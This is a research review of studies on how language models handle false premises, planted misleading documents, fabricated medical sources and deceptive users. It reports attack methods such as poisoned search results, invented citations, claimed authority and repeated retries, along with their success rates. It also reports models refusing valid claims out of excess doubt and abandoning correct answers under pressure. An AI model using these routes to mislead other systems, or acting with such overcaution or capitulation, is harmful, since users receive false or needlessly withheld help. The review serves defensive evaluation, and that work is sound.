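In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise unsupported steps but still give credit for valid partial reasoning. They report fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy.

### Recognising a falsehood and using it anyway

Deep-research agents are models that search for information over many steps and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested whether misleading documents could lead these agents to false conclusions. For each of 100 research tasks, they had DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent a false conclusion and write documents supporting it. One task was about how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The documents recommended a software feature that does not exist, citing an invented benchmark and review. The researchers added such documents to the agents' search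 results without publishing them online.

They tested two open agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. Without a misleading document, none of the reports endorsed the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did, not counting reports that only mentioned it. Adding more documents made little difference. The average was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. However, it received the documents as local files, which there may be more reason to trust than search results.

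Five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, had all flagged each of the 5,933 documents as misleading. The researchers kept only documents that all five had flagged, so the models might miss other misleading documents. But the agents' failures cannot be explained simply by their models being unable to recognise the falsehoods. An agent writing a report has many sources and a goal other than verifying a single claim.

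The timing of the documents mattered much more than their position in the search results. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Further research may give an agent a chance to find better evidence, but agents filtered out very little while writing. Documents that looked like research papers misled the agents in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts.

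### When the supplied text conflicts with medical knowledge

Developers usually want a medical assistant to follow the evidence it is given, because it is then less likely to make things up. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (January 2026) tested what happens when that evidence is absurd or dangerous. They took 203 questions about the effects of treatments, along with reports of the clinical trials that answered them, and replaced each treatment with a made-up word, a different medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

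Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. Without the trial reports, they answered "uncertain" more often for strange treatments than for real ones. With the reports, they gave much the same answers for both. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that the model had noticed a problem. Other responses explained the problem away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

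Mo and colleagues also examined how a Qwen model internally represented the word "toaster" as it read reports that described a toaster as a treatment. They used a probe trained to distinguish everyday objects from treatments. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. It did not when the word appeared in random sentences from other trials. They tested only one word, but the result suggests how repeated evidence can override what a model knows.

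Not all of these answers are mistakes. If someone asks what a set of trials found, an accurate summary should report their results, even if the trials look fabricated. In the multiple-choice version, "uncertain" meant that the evidence was weak or missing, so the models had no label for an impossible treatment. But they behaved similarly when they could answer in their own words. A model could have summarised the trials and added that heroin is dangerous or that a bowling ball is not a medicine. Mo and colleagues leave open where models should stop following the supplied evidence.

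### Making a check affect the answer

Warning a model about a falsehood may not be enough to stop it from using the falsehood. Mo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible or dangerous evidence, then gave two smaller models the evidence with these warnings. The smaller models showed more awareness of the problem in their reasoning and became slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Having them answer from their own knowledge first gave similar results. Telling all nine models to be sceptical also had little effect. For every model, the share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

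Zhu, Li and colleagues tried two defences with DeerFlow. The first was an instruction to confirm important claims with primary or independent sources. In the second, another agent applied the extract-and-check procedure to the finished report. It picked out the important claims and searched for evidence on each, then kept supported claims, corrected contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest. The table shows the range across the three models.

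| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the two defences worked best for two of the three models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it did worse than either defence alone. One likely reason is that the check did not use an independent source. The checking agent searched the same collection that contained the misleading documents, so it could find one again and accept it as support.

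A check also has to change the steps that follow it. A warning leaves the false document in place for the model to use, while DEDUCE's plan specifies what the model should correct before it answers. This may explain why the plan helped more, although the studies used different tasks. One check at the start of a long task is not enough, because new evidence can arrive just before the model writes its conclusion. Zhu, Li and colleagues therefore recommend verifying evidence whenever it enters the research and again when the agent writes the report.

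Mo and colleagues argue that the problem probably has to be solved in training. Rewarding detection alone would not be enough, because a model could flag a document and still rely on it. Developers could penalise this, just as SURE penalises models that notice missing information and answer anyway, but none of these studies tested such a penalty.

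## What does premise checking cost on sound questions?

Methods that help models catch more false premises usually also lead them to reject more true ones. Most questions people ask are sound, so a model that checks premises badly can serve its users worse than one that simply answers. The wrong rejections come mainly from the check itself, because models often judge a true claim false when they can't confirm it.

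### Four benchmarks and four families of methods

In August 2026, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen measured how much premise checking hurts performance on sound questions. They used four benchmarks that contain both sound questions and questions with false premises: CREPE (forum questions), (QA)² (search queries), Cancer-Myth (patients' questions) and Syn-QA². A program created the matched questions in Syn-QA² by swapping names in a database of facts. For example, one Syn-QA² question asks what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

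They compared plain answering with four families of methods:

- prompting, which tells the model to look for false assumptions, sometimes with wording that a program has tuned to score well
- extract-and-check, in three versions
- disabling a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, because earlier research had linked them to errors on false-premise questions
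- fine-tuning with the FalseQA recipe.

The models were Gemini 3 Flash and four open models with roughly 8 billion parameters. Gemini also graded the replies. In a check on three of the benchmarks, its grades were at least as close to the consensus as those of individual human graders. The check left out Cancer-Myth, which requires medical expertise.

In almost all settings, methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on sound ones. The table shows this for Gemini on Cancer-Myth when it had no passages to consult. The percentages are the share of replies that earned the top grade of 5. The last column, calculated from the published grades, weights sound questions at 87% and false-premise questions at 13%.

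| Method | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally | Weighted score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Instruction to look for errors first | 54% | 55% | 3.80 |
| Basic extract-and-check | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| Extract-and-check with written feedback (PreWoMe) | 87% | 55% | 3.75 |
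| Extract-and-check on a restated question | 84% | 53% | 3.59 |
| Prompt tuned only on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Asking first whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

Sound questions fared worst when Gemini was asked whether a question contained a false assumption, because it then rejected nearly all of them. When the same method included a web search, Gemini fully corrected only 28% of the false premises but answered 99% of the sound questions normally. The search seems to have changed how readily Gemini objected more than how well it could tell sound questions from those with false premises.

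Disabling attention heads changed little. On Cancer-Myth, Qwen 2.5 7B still fully corrected none of the false premises and still answered all the sound questions. The researchers chose which heads to disable based on experiments with questions about films, so other heads might work better.

Wang and colleagues conclude that better performance on false premises "consistently" hurts performance on sound questions, but there were exceptions. On Syn-QA² without passages, Gemma 4 E4B fully answered 25% of the sound questions when it answered plainly, and it hedged on another 53%. With PreWoMe, it fully answered 59% of them and also corrected more false premises.

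### How the FalseQA recipe fared

The researchers tried the FalseQA recipe on Qwen 2.5 7B and got poor results on both benchmarks that had enough training data. On Cancer-Myth, the share of false-premise questions where the model's answer earned one of the top two grades rose from 1% to 89%, but the model also rejected every sound cancer question.

The training data probably explains this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so the only sound examples in training came from a collection of school science questions. The model could therefore succeed by learning to object to anything about cancer. The original recipe included a matched sound question for every false one, so this was not a fair test of that recipe.

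CREPE supplied both false-premise and sound questions from the same Reddit forum. Training on them caused little over-correction, but it didn't teach the model to catch false premises. The share of false premises it fully corrected fell from 20% to 13%, and the share of sound questions it answered normally fell from 97% to 92%. FalseQA's obvious absurdities are apparently much easier to learn from than the mistakes people make on Reddit.

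### How common false premises are

Plain answering had the best weighted score overall, followed by the prompt tuned on both kinds of question. The two tied at 4.65 on Cancer-Myth, averaged over the four amounts of evidence available to Gemini, but plain answering scored higher on CREPE and Syn-QA².

This ranking depends on the estimate that 13% of questions have a false premise. Wang and colleagues based the estimate on messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One researcher labelled them until 100 had a clear label, skipping any that were not in English, were not really questions or needed specialist knowledge to judge. Other annotators then labelled the same 100.

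The 13% estimate is rough. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone means the true share could be between about 7% and 21%. The annotators also agreed on only 85% of the labels, so they disagreed about more questions than the 13 counted as having a false premise. But even if the true share were 21%, plain answering would beat every method in the table except the prompt tuned on both kinds of question.

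The score also doesn't measure whether answers to sound questions are correct, so a model that simply answers them can hardly lose points. If checking a claim sometimes helped a model give a better answer, the score would not reflect the improvement.

### Why most objections would be mistaken

Wang and colleagues tested the checking step alone to find out where extract-and-check fails. They gave the models correctly extracted presuppositions and asked whether each was true or false. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini without passages caught 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 32.8% of the true ones. On Syn-QA² with a web search, it caught 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones.

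Sound questions are far more common than questions with false premises, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces more wrong objections than right ones. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question with one presupposition, and 130 of those presuppositions are false.

| | Cancer-Myth, no passages | Syn-QA², web search |
|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions caught, out of 130 | 121 | 122 |
| True presuppositions rejected, out of 870 | 585 | 206 |
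| Share of objections that are justified | 17% | 37% |

A checker that caught 93.7% of false presuppositions would have to accept about 86% of true ones for half of its objections to be justified, and more than 98% for nine in ten to be justified.

The more presuppositions a sound question has, the more likely a checker is to wrongly reject at least one of them. If a question has three true presuppositions and the checker accepts each with a probability of 76.3%, independently of the others, it accepts all three only 44% of the time.

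A complete system does not always act on its check, so its error rates can differ from those of the check alone. Basic extract-and-check challenged about 32% of the sound questions in Cancer-Myth, far fewer than the check alone would suggest, but it also clearly corrected only 57% of the false premises. If 13% of questions had false premises, about 21% of its objections would be justified, compared with about 71% for the prompt tuned on both sound and false-premise questions.

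The test's design may explain part of the problem. The prompt allowed only the words "true" and "false", so a model that couldn't verify a claim had no way to say so. Restating a presupposition can also remove the context that made it reasonable. In one of the sound cancer questions, a man says his pregnant wife's oncologist recommended ending the pregnancy because of her breast cancer. The researchers recorded the presupposition as a general claim that termination is recommended for breast cancer treatment. A careful checker could reject that claim without misjudging the man's question.

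In all eight comparisons with the same evidence, Gemini accepted fewer true presuppositions when it reasoned first. On Cancer-Myth without passages, the share it accepted fell from 32.8% to 21.6%.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* similarly found that telling small models to point out false assumptions in CREPE questions made them object more often but didn't help them recognise which premises were false. Qwen 2.5 7B objected to 76% of false-premise questions and 78% of sound ones. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better, but it also made up corrections. For example, it wrote that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

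The same study reduced objections to sound questions by telling the model to check premises only on the 35% of questions that a probe of its internal numbers rated most doubtful. Llama then objected to 14% of sound questions instead of 57%, but it also objected to only 42% of false premises instead of 74%. If 13% of questions had false premises, the share of justified objections would rise from 16% to 31%, so most objections would still be unjustified.

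### Rejecting valid causes

Models also show excess doubt when judging whether one thing caused another. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested five models on short scenarios, each with a claim about cause and effect. Some claims were valid, and others contained a classic error, such as blaming a drug for deaths when doctors give it only to the sickest patients.

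All five models rejected at least 96% of the invalid claims. GPT-4-Turbo also accepted all 50 valid ones, and GPT-5.2 accepted 90%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 60% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 40%. In one scenario, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary, but almost every cause depends on other conditions like these.

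Chang suggests that safety training may teach models to refuse as a rule of thumb, but acknowledges that the models' behaviour alone cannot establish this. The Claude models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

These models were too sceptical of claims, but they also gave way too easily when users doubted their answers. In a separate test, the user responded to each answer by saying they suspected it was wrong and asking the model to think again. Haiku abandoned 76% of its correct answers and Sonnet 75%, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2.

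Chang also reports that GPT-5.2 hedged too much on questions about what would have happened otherwise, answering "conditional" 92% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the benchmark treats two nearly identical examples differently. When a machine beeped after Bob pressed a button, GPT-5.2's reply that the beep might have had another trigger was counted as a failure, but in the other example, about a light, "conditional" is the correct answer. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark that Chang helped to create, counts a refusal as good only if it identifies the missing information, so "more research is needed" is not enough.

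### Correcting a belief instead of reporting it

A question about what someone believes can be sound even if the belief is false. If a user says "I believe that the Earth is flat. Do I believe that the Earth is flat?", the correct answer is yes. Models often answer whether the Earth is flat instead. Stanford (2025) reported that this problem affected even the most powerful of the 24 models in the original study.

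Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open models on 500 true and 500 false statements, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", models were 28 percentage points more likely to confirm the user's belief if it was true than if it was false. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", models more often confirmed the user's doubt when the statement was false.

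Nguyen and Salim added three instructions to test whether fact-checking caused the errors. The table shows how often models confirmed beliefs that users expressed with "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain".

| Instruction about fact-checking | False beliefs confirmed | True beliefs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 86.2% |
| Required | 37.2% | 84.4% |
| Optional | 56.8% | 87.1% |
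| Forbidden | 80.7% | 94.5% |

All three instructions also included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief. That reminder might have helped by itself, but the version that left fact-checking optional raised the score on false beliefs by only 8.5 points, compared with 32.4 points for the version that forbade it. Most of the gain therefore probably came from stopping the fact-checking.

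The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. When they checked the facts behind a false belief, they answered correctly 25% of the time, and 76% when they did not. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B correctly objected that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, but then wrongly answered that the user did not suppose it.

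The weakness varies by model. Without added instructions, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs expressed with "I believe" and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93%, while a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model confirmed only 33%.

Banning fact-checking entirely would also suppress useful corrections, so the model needs to recognise what the user wants. For example, someone dictating notes about a friend's beliefs needs an accurate record of them, and the model can add a correction afterwards if the friend's mistake matters.

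### When checking is worth the cost

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better evidence can reduce over-correction. On Syn-QA², four retrieved passages raised the share of true presuppositions that Llama 3 8B accepted from 23% to 44%. Gemini benefited less, accepting 74% with no passages, 68% with four passages, and 76% with a web search. On Cancer-Myth, web search gave slightly worse results than no evidence.

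Stronger models might also face a smaller trade-off. Wang and colleagues tested four small models and Gemini, and all five could answer plainly without challenging sound CREPE questions. But with plain answers, the small models fully corrected only 16% to 42% of the false premises, while Gemini corrected 70%. A more capable model can therefore correct more false premises without challenging more sound questions, even if adding a checking step to a given model usually does not achieve this. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison on the strongest models of late 2026.

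Checking premises is more worthwhile where false premises are more common or more dangerous. Wang and colleagues note that people without specialist knowledge may ask more false-premise questions about medicine and law, and their sample excluded questions that needed such knowledge to judge. On the Cancer-Myth grades, PreWoMe would score higher than plain answering if more than about 37% of questions had a false premise. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question would do so above about 12%.

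Those thresholds assume that a lost point does equal harm on both kinds of question. If a point lost on a false-premise question did four times as much harm as one lost on a sound question, PreWoMe would be worth using even if only 13% of questions had false premises. The difference might be that large when a patient wrongly believes that a cancer is untreatable.

But needless corrections can be dangerous too, because they could make a patient doubt a diagnosis they had understood correctly. In the original Cancer-Myth study, cautionary prompts led models to challenge up to 65% of the sound questions. Models trained on drug names refused some requests to publicise real recalls. Even if 30% of patients' questions contained a false presupposition, only about 37% of the objections from Gemini's check without passages would be justified.

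## What changes when the user states a falsehood on purpose?

A user who lies to get harmful help wants the model to miss the falsehood, unlike an honestly mistaken user, who benefits when the model finds it. The deceptive user can choose claims that the model cannot check, answer its questions untruthfully, and try again after a refusal. Premise checking can catch lies that contradict well-known facts, but it offers little protection against others. The most closely related experiments are on misinformation and user pressure, so they provide only indirect evidence about people seeking harmful help.

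### Honest error and deliberate deception

Someone who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol benefits from learning that they are the same drug, and has no reason to hide anything that would help the model notice the mistake. Honest mistakes can be about anything, so many contradict facts the model knows. A deceptive user chooses a falsehood for its effect, often a claim about their job, their purpose or their permission to do something.

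| | Honest mistake | Deliberate falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | An accurate answer | Help that the truth would not get them |
| What is false | Something the user misremembers or misunderstands | Something the user expects the model to accept |
| What a correction does | Lets the user ask a better question | Shows the user which claim failed |
| Reply to a clarifying question | Usually true | Whatever makes help most likely |
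| After a refusal | The user explains, or drops the request | The user can try a different claim |

The model often cannot tell whether a user has stated a falsehood on purpose or by mistake, because the message can be the same in both cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude usually cannot verify what people say about themselves or their intentions. It suggests imagining that 1,000 people sent the message and choosing the reply that would be best overall.

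### What a clarifying question reveals

Suppose 1% of the people who send a certain request intend harm, and the model asks every sender why they want to know. Of the malicious users, 95% give a harmless-sounding reason, and so do 99% of the others. The table shows the results for 100,000 people.

| | Harmless-sounding reply | Any other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 950 | 50 |
| Other users | 98,010 | 990 |
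| Share who are malicious | 0.96% | 4.8% |

A harmless-sounding reply therefore lowers the probability that the user is malicious only from 1% to 0.96%. Any other reply raises it to 4.8%, but if the model refused everyone who gave such a reply, it would turn away about 20 honest people for each malicious one.

Such a small change rarely affects what the model should do. Let *m* be the share of malicious users and *h* the harm from helping one of them, measured in multiples of the benefit from helping an honest user. Helping everyone does more good than harm if

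*h* < (1 − *m*) / *m*

If 1% of the people making a request intend to misuse it, answering does more good than harm as long as misuse does less than 99 times as much harm as honest use does good. A harmless-sounding reply to a clarifying question raises that limit to 103, so the reply would change the decision only for requests between the two limits. By contrast, when an honest traveller is asked which flight they want, their reply fully resolves the ambiguity.

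The result depends on how well malicious users lie. If only half of them could give a harmless-sounding reply, such a reply would lower the estimated chance that a user is malicious to 0.51%, a more useful reduction. Asking about a user's purpose can therefore catch careless or impulsive people, but not those who have prepared a story.

The 1% is an assumption, and the true share varies by subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% of the whole sample, or about five conversations, contained requests that violated the company's election policies. If every violation occurred in a conversation about elections, about 0.4% of those conversations contained one. This figure is very rough, because it rests on so few conversations and the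 count may miss people who hid their purpose. A harmless-sounding reply would lower a starting suspicion of 0.4% to 0.38%.

Since the reply reveals so little, the decision depends mostly on how much harm the help could cause. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, which means treating the harm as about a million times the benefit. It considers other tasks acceptable even if most of the people asking mean harm, because those people could do little damage or because the help is very valuable to everyone else.

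### Repeated attempts

A check that catches 90% of false claims would serve honest users well, because nine in ten mistaken people would get a correction and most would then stop. A deceptive user can continue. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

If a check catches 90% of deliberate falsehoods and each attempt is independent, a user has a 41% chance of getting at least one past it in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. If the check caught 99%, the chance over ten attempts would still be about 10%. Keeping it below 1% would require catching 99.9%.

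Real attempts are not fully independent. The formula overstates the risk if the model always rejects a particular claim, because repeating the claim achieves nothing. It understates the risk if the user learns from each refusal and does better on later attempts.

A provider can also limit the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access to its systems. If the company closed an account after the third caught attempt, the chance of success in the example would be 27%, however many more the user had planned. This protection works only if the company can link the attempts to one person, which a model usually cannot do from a single conversation.

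### Harmful requests with true premises

A request can be harmful even if everything in it is true. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks how to carve a knife in order to kill their sister. If the user is telling the truth, a premise check would find nothing to correct, but the model should still refuse because of the stated purpose.

Users often don't state their purpose either. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which studies how people react to refusals, pairs ordinary questions with both harmless and malicious reasons for asking. A person who asks about theories of alien life may be curious, or may be making a documentary that fabricates evidence, and the question and its premises are the same in both cases.

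Premise checking is still useful despite this objection. The truth of the user's story matters only when help is appropriate if a claim is true and dangerous if it is false. For example, a request to change the email address on an account is routine from the owner, but from anyone else it is an attempt to steal the account. The story doesn't matter for a warning about which household chemicals not to mix, which is acceptable whatever the user's reason, or for help with a biological weapon, which is never acceptable.

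Developers therefore need a separate judgement of harm. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) proposes a system that checks both the user's intent and the harmfulness of the model's reply before the user sees it. It argues that filters that look only for harmful content can block legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the guidelines for its own models, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which list minimising harm and faithfulness to human intent as separate values. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the document also treats harmful instructions from users and the model's own failures as different sources of risk.

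### Corrections that supply harmful knowledge

Correcting a false premise can do harm. If someone describes a dangerous plan and gets a detail wrong, they could use a full correction to make the plan work.

If a user says that two cleaning products are safe to mix, replying that they produce a toxic gas could in principle help someone who wants to make it. Anthropic considers such warnings acceptable because the information is easy to find, protects many people and adds little to what a malicious person could already do. It wants Claude to be more hesitant about giving detailed instructions for making the gas. Deliberate falsehoods are therefore a serious problem mainly when the correct fact is both dangerous and hard to obtain. In that case, the model can decline without revealing which detail was wrong.

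Training for premise checking could make a model less likely to withhold dangerous corrections. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's grading scale and the Abstain-R1 reward both favour replies that explain the fault, and neither penalises dangerous explanations. A developer using such rewards would need separate training examples in which the best reply withholds the correction.

### Fabricated medical sources

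A user can support a false claim with invented evidence. In *Why LLMs Give In* (August 2026), Ping, Çarık and colleagues tested how five open models respond to this. They took 500 medical questions with verified answers, had a language model write a plausible false claim about each, and had a physician check the claims. A simulated user either included the claim in the first message or raised it after the model had answered correctly. The user gave no evidence, cited one invented article, or claimed an expert consensus based on invented guidelines.

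The researchers also varied whether the user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials. The table shows how often the models gave in to the false claim.

| User's evidence | Claim in the first message | Claim after a correct answer |
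|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Invented guidelines | 3.1% | 5.7% |

On average, invented evidence made the models more likely to give in when it came with the question, but less likely when it came after they had answered, possibly because a model that has already answered can concentrate on the challenge. The researchers analysed the reasoning of two models and found that 24% of sentences assessed the user's claim, evidence or credibility when the invented sources came later, compared with 18% when they came at the start. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish the cause. The models also differed. Qwen2.5-72B gave in more often when the user followed its answer with one invented article (12.6%) than with no evidence (7.9%).

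Answering first does not by itself keep models from giving in, since they gave in nearly three times as often after answering (7.0% overall) as before (2.5%). When reasoning about a challenge, the models sometimes focused on their own earlier answer instead of the medical facts. When more than 40% of the reasoning focused on that answer, they gave in about 77% of the time, though such cases were rare.

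The user's claimed role also mattered, even though the models could not check it. After answering correctly, the models gave in to 9.0% of users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% of those who claimed to be laypeople. Putting the verified answer in the instructions reduced the rate of giving in from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came in the first message, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when it came later.

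### Misleading context in medical exams

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026) found far higher failure rates after adding false statements to 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Each statement supported a particular wrong answer, for example by misstating a threshold that determines how doctors should treat a melanoma. Across 11 configurations of current models, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when a question included one of these statements. The models changed 51.5% of their previously correct answers, usually to the option the statement supported.

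The models abandoned 18.5% of their correct answers when the false statement was presented as a patient's belief, 65.2% when it was presented as plain fact, and 69.5% when it seemed to come from an authority such as a clinical guideline. A deceptive user can choose how to present a claim, so an average over all three may understate the risk they pose.

These differences may also help explain why Ping and colleagues found much lower rates. In their study, a user always stated the false claim, and the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list that contained the falsehood. The two studies also used different models and questions, so their results don't give a single rate at which models accept medical falsehoods.

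In another version of the test, the models saw a false statement for every wrong option and a true one for the correct option. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without the statements, though the models still abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers. Competing evidence helps a model detect a falsehood, but a deceptive user has no reason to provide it.

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers, down from 39.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abandoned 54.0%, up from 37.5%. Warning the models that the added context might be false lowered the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested.

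Clinicians and clinical students then reviewed 89 replies to questions with misleading context. They judged that 38% were wrong, relied on the falsehood and could cause serious harm. The figure probably overstates how common such replies are, because 84% of the reviewed replies were wrong, compared with 62% of answers across the benchmark.

It may be reasonable for a model to follow an apparent guideline. Doctors rely on guidelines too, and without the warning the models had no particular reason to expect false ones. The reviewers also found that the original answer was still correct in only 84% of the questions they checked, so some apparent failures may be due to faulty test questions.

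### Correction or manipulation?

A model that never changes its answer would resist every false claim, but nobody could correct it. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (October 2026), Basta, Haghighi and colleagues measured whether models can tell a valid correction from a false one. For each of seven models, they selected questions it consistently answered correctly and questions it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then disagreed in the same words in both cases, pushing for a wrong answer to the first set and the right answer to the second.

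The researchers separated two properties with formulas from signal detection theory, which describes decisions made under uncertainty:

- Discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Reluctance to concede: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of valid corrections the model accepts, and *F* is the share of false ones it accepts. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts 80% of valid corrections and 25% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1.5, as does a model that accepts 95% of valid corrections and 57% of false ones. The two models distinguish corrections from falsehoods about equally well, but the second concedes much more readily, with a *c* of −0.9 instead of −0.1.

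The two GPT-6 models in the test did best, with *d*′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and conceded to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong.

When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to concede, and four of them became worse at telling whether the user was right. The models could not look the books up, but the books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles could have used them as a clue.

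Stronger wording and repetition added little. In 55 of 56 comparisons, the models were most likely to give in at the first challenge. The 65% calculated for ten attempts therefore probably overstates what a user can achieve by insisting within one conversation. One reason is that a model gives in on its weakest questions at the first challenge, which leaves those on which it is firmer. The experiment did not test a user who learns from a refusal and returns with a different claim.

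Basta and colleagues also tested an instruction to change an answer only when a new check or a sound argument supported the change. When the user claimed expertise, the instruction cut Llama's acceptance of false corrections from 97% to 11%, but it also cut its acceptance of valid ones from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also accepted fewer corrections overall, without getting better at telling valid ones from false ones. Premise checking causes the same trade-off on sound questions.

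Models were also instructed to accept claims about the user's own situation that only the user could verify. This is sensible when users are honest, and Bob treats Alice's remark about her sister the same way. But a deceptive user would choose exactly this kind of claim.

### Lies that a model can catch

Premise checking works much better when the model can compare a claim with something reliable. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the models act as customer-support agents. The rules allowed them to change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never changed an address without confirmation, and they completed at least 98% of the confirmed requests. Llama was one of the five, even though it had given in to nearly every user who disputed its answers.

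The smallest model, Ministral 3B, was less reliable and changed the address without confirmation in 36% of conversations where the user claimed authority. The experiment covered only one simple task, with a rule that specified exactly which source to trust, so the five successful models might do worse when the rules are less clear.

Well-known facts can serve the same purpose as the system message. The models in Ping and colleagues' study resisted more than 90% of false medical claims, and GPT-OSS-120B resisted more than 99%. They were weakest on questions about how common diseases are and who is at risk, where they gave in 16.6% of the time, possibly because precise figures are harder to recall. Outside sources can also help. On the hardest questions in MedMisBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 16.1% of its correct answers when it had a search tool, down from 81.5% without one. The smaller Flash-Lite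 model still abandoned 40.7% with the tool.

A model that catches some deliberate falsehoods leaves a deceptive user with fewer that work. This is worthwhile even if some get through, because other safeguards can catch some of the rest. But a test with a fixed set of falsehoods will overstate the protection if users adapt. Suppose a check catches 90% of the lies that contradict known facts and none of the others. If half of all lies contradict known facts, the check catches 45% of them all. If users switch to claims the model cannot check, so that only a tenth of lies contradict known facts, it catches 9%.

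Basta and colleagues suggest giving models ways to verify what users claim. A company can verify account ownership by sending a code to the address on file. Some professions have public registers, but a name on a register does not prove that the user is that person, and no register records why someone is asking.

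## Does this training protect against misuse?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether training a model to reject false premises also makes it refuse more harmful requests. Two related findings are much better supported. A single training method can make models resist both mistaken and malicious users, if the training covers both problems. Models also become safer when they practise recovering from bad reasoning, which resembles correcting a false premise. But both approaches include harmful requests in training, so neither shows that training on honest mistakes alone would protect against misuse.

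### Does premise training reduce harmful help?

This training may help protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse, usually by surrounding the request with misleading text. Chen and colleagues, who trained models to reject requests that treated two names for one drug as different drugs, argue that too much emphasis on helpfulness leaves models open to jailbreaks and also causes sycophancy, or agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. If they are right, a model that learns to put accuracy before helpfulness might resist both.

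Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether this training protects against misuse. They mention jailbreaking in the caption of a chart comparing the models before and after training, but in the text they name no jailbreak benchmark and give no score for one. The ten benchmarks they list test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. They report only "negligible performance degradation across all tasks". Even if those tasks included a jailbreak test, this would mean only that the training didn't make the models much easier to misuse.

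Premise training could directly prevent one kind of misuse, spreading falsehoods. For example, Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so a letter warning patients to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol would mislead them whether the person requesting it is confused or malicious. A model that rejects the request prevents this in either case. But many harmful requests contain no false premise to reject.

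The closest evidence suggests that a model can learn to flag false premises without learning to refuse harmful requests. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), models that had already lost their safeguards learned to admit when they could not complete a request, but largely continued to help with harmful ones. Models with working safeguards might respond differently to the same training.

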